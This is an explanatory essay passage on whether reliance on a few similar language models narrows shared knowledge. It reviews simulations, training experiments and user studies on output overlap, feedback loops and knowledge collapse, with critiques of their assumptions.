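Truthfulness and political neutrality can conflict. On a settled factual question that divides political parties, a truthful answer will favour one of them. An agency could require accuracy on factual questions and a fair account of the main positions on questions of value, but someone would still have to decide which questions are factual and which are about values.

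### One filter for everyone

People worry about political control of language models partly because one system can reach so many people, and the same concern applies to filters with no political purpose. If ten people consult different sources, and each source independently has a 30% chance of omitting some valid answer, the chance that all ten people miss it is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. If they all rely on the same source, the chance is 30%. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on a few similar models reduces the range of viewpoints in circulation and gives the companies behind those models influence over which issues people consider important.

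Using several models helps less than the calculation suggests, because they leave out some of the same answers. In the study of professions, the ten models' separate totals for ordinary requests add up to 538 names, but these include only 227 different people.

An older study, *Growing a Tail* (Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues, 2024), found much greater overlap. The researchers repeatedly asked six models to list three influential people from the nineteenth century, and the 180 names they received included only 10 different people. Ten users of the social network X gave 28 names, 25 of them different. With a higher temperature and a request for diverse perspectives, the six models together named 33 to 37 different people. The human sample was small and came from replies to one researcher's account, where people could perhaps see earlier replies and avoid repeating them.

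**Peterson's model.** Could such overlap make a society's knowledge narrower over time? Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used a simulation to find conditions under which it would. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails, and each round works as follows:

1. Each person decides whether to learn by traditional methods, to learn from AI at a discount, or not to learn at all.
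2. Traditional learning draws an idea from the whole curve. AI draws only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average in the default version.
3. Public knowledge becomes a smoothed curve through the 100 most recent ideas.
4. People earn more when their idea moves public knowledge closer to the true curve, and they use past earnings to decide how to learn next time.

Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range of what there is to know. The limits on what AI supplies then narrow to match that knowledge.

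Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 with no discount on AI, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. Peterson describes beliefs under the 20% discount as 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

Peterson's result depends on strong assumptions. On a normal curve, a cut at 0.75 standard deviations from the mean removes about 45% of the probability. With a cut at two standard deviations, which removes about 5%, Peterson found a minimal effect. The cut is also the same for every user, whereas real models differ and a follow-up question can bring out rarer answers. Wright and colleagues measured a rise in the variety of models' claims since 2022, which conflicts with the assumption that AI's range can only shrink.

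The generations mattered even more, because without them public knowledge lost its tails but did not get steadily worse. People who quickly learned that rare knowledge was valuable also offset much of the damage. Peterson's simulation therefore supports the claim that collapse requires cheap AI with a narrow range, people who are slow to notice what is missing, and some process that passes each generation's losses on to the next.

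**Loops between models and their sources.** AI systems could create a loop by learning from one another's output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that models' answers collapse when they retrieve documents they wrote themselves. It adds that human authors could produce the same loop. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and write an article around the list. If ChatGPT later retrieved that article, it would appear to confirm the original answer. Detecting AI-written text wouldn't help, because a person wrote the article. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results can create a similar loop, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

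In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether using several models slows this kind of decline. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote new text. The researchers pooled the new text, divided it among the copies for the next round, and repeated this ten times. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

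A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but then it declined sharply. Four models had the best average over all ten rounds. Sixteen models started badly and improved. With a larger model, sixteen copies did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text reduced the differences between the groups but hardly changed the best number of models.

Dividing the text also gives each model less of the increasingly poor material to learn from. This explains part of the benefit, but Hodel and West's further tests suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Their models had at most 355 million parameters and trained almost entirely on artificial text, unlike commercial models. The experiment also measured how well models predict text, which is weak evidence of what people know.

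AI could slow the growth of shared knowledge even if its answers are accurate and varied, according to an economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Good advice from AI makes this effort less worthwhile, so shared knowledge grows more slowly. It could even gradually disappear, according to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the research centre that published the paper.

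*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but objects that the result depends on how much less effort people make when AI is available, which the paper doesn't measure. It also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clear counterexample, although an AI's discovery adds to what people know only if some of them make the effort to understand it. One proposed remedy, making AI less precise so that people keep learning, would be hard to sustain when users can switch to a more accurate competitor.

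The simulations and the training experiment contain no real users. Wu and colleagues cite one study that does, by Padmakumar and He. In it, people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model's help produced less varied essays than people who wrote without it. This is evidence that a model's narrowness can spread to its users' writing. It doesn't show that the writers knew fewer arguments afterwards, or that essays they wrote without help a month later would still have been less varied.

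To test directly whether an assistant with a narrow range reduces the variety of answers a group knows, researchers would give some classes or workplaces that kind of assistant, some an assistant that offers alternatives, and some no assistant. Months later, they would ask everyone the same open questions without AI and count the different valid answers in each group as a whole. Counting only what each person knows could miss the effect, because every student might learn one more proof than before while the class as a whole knows fewer different proofs.
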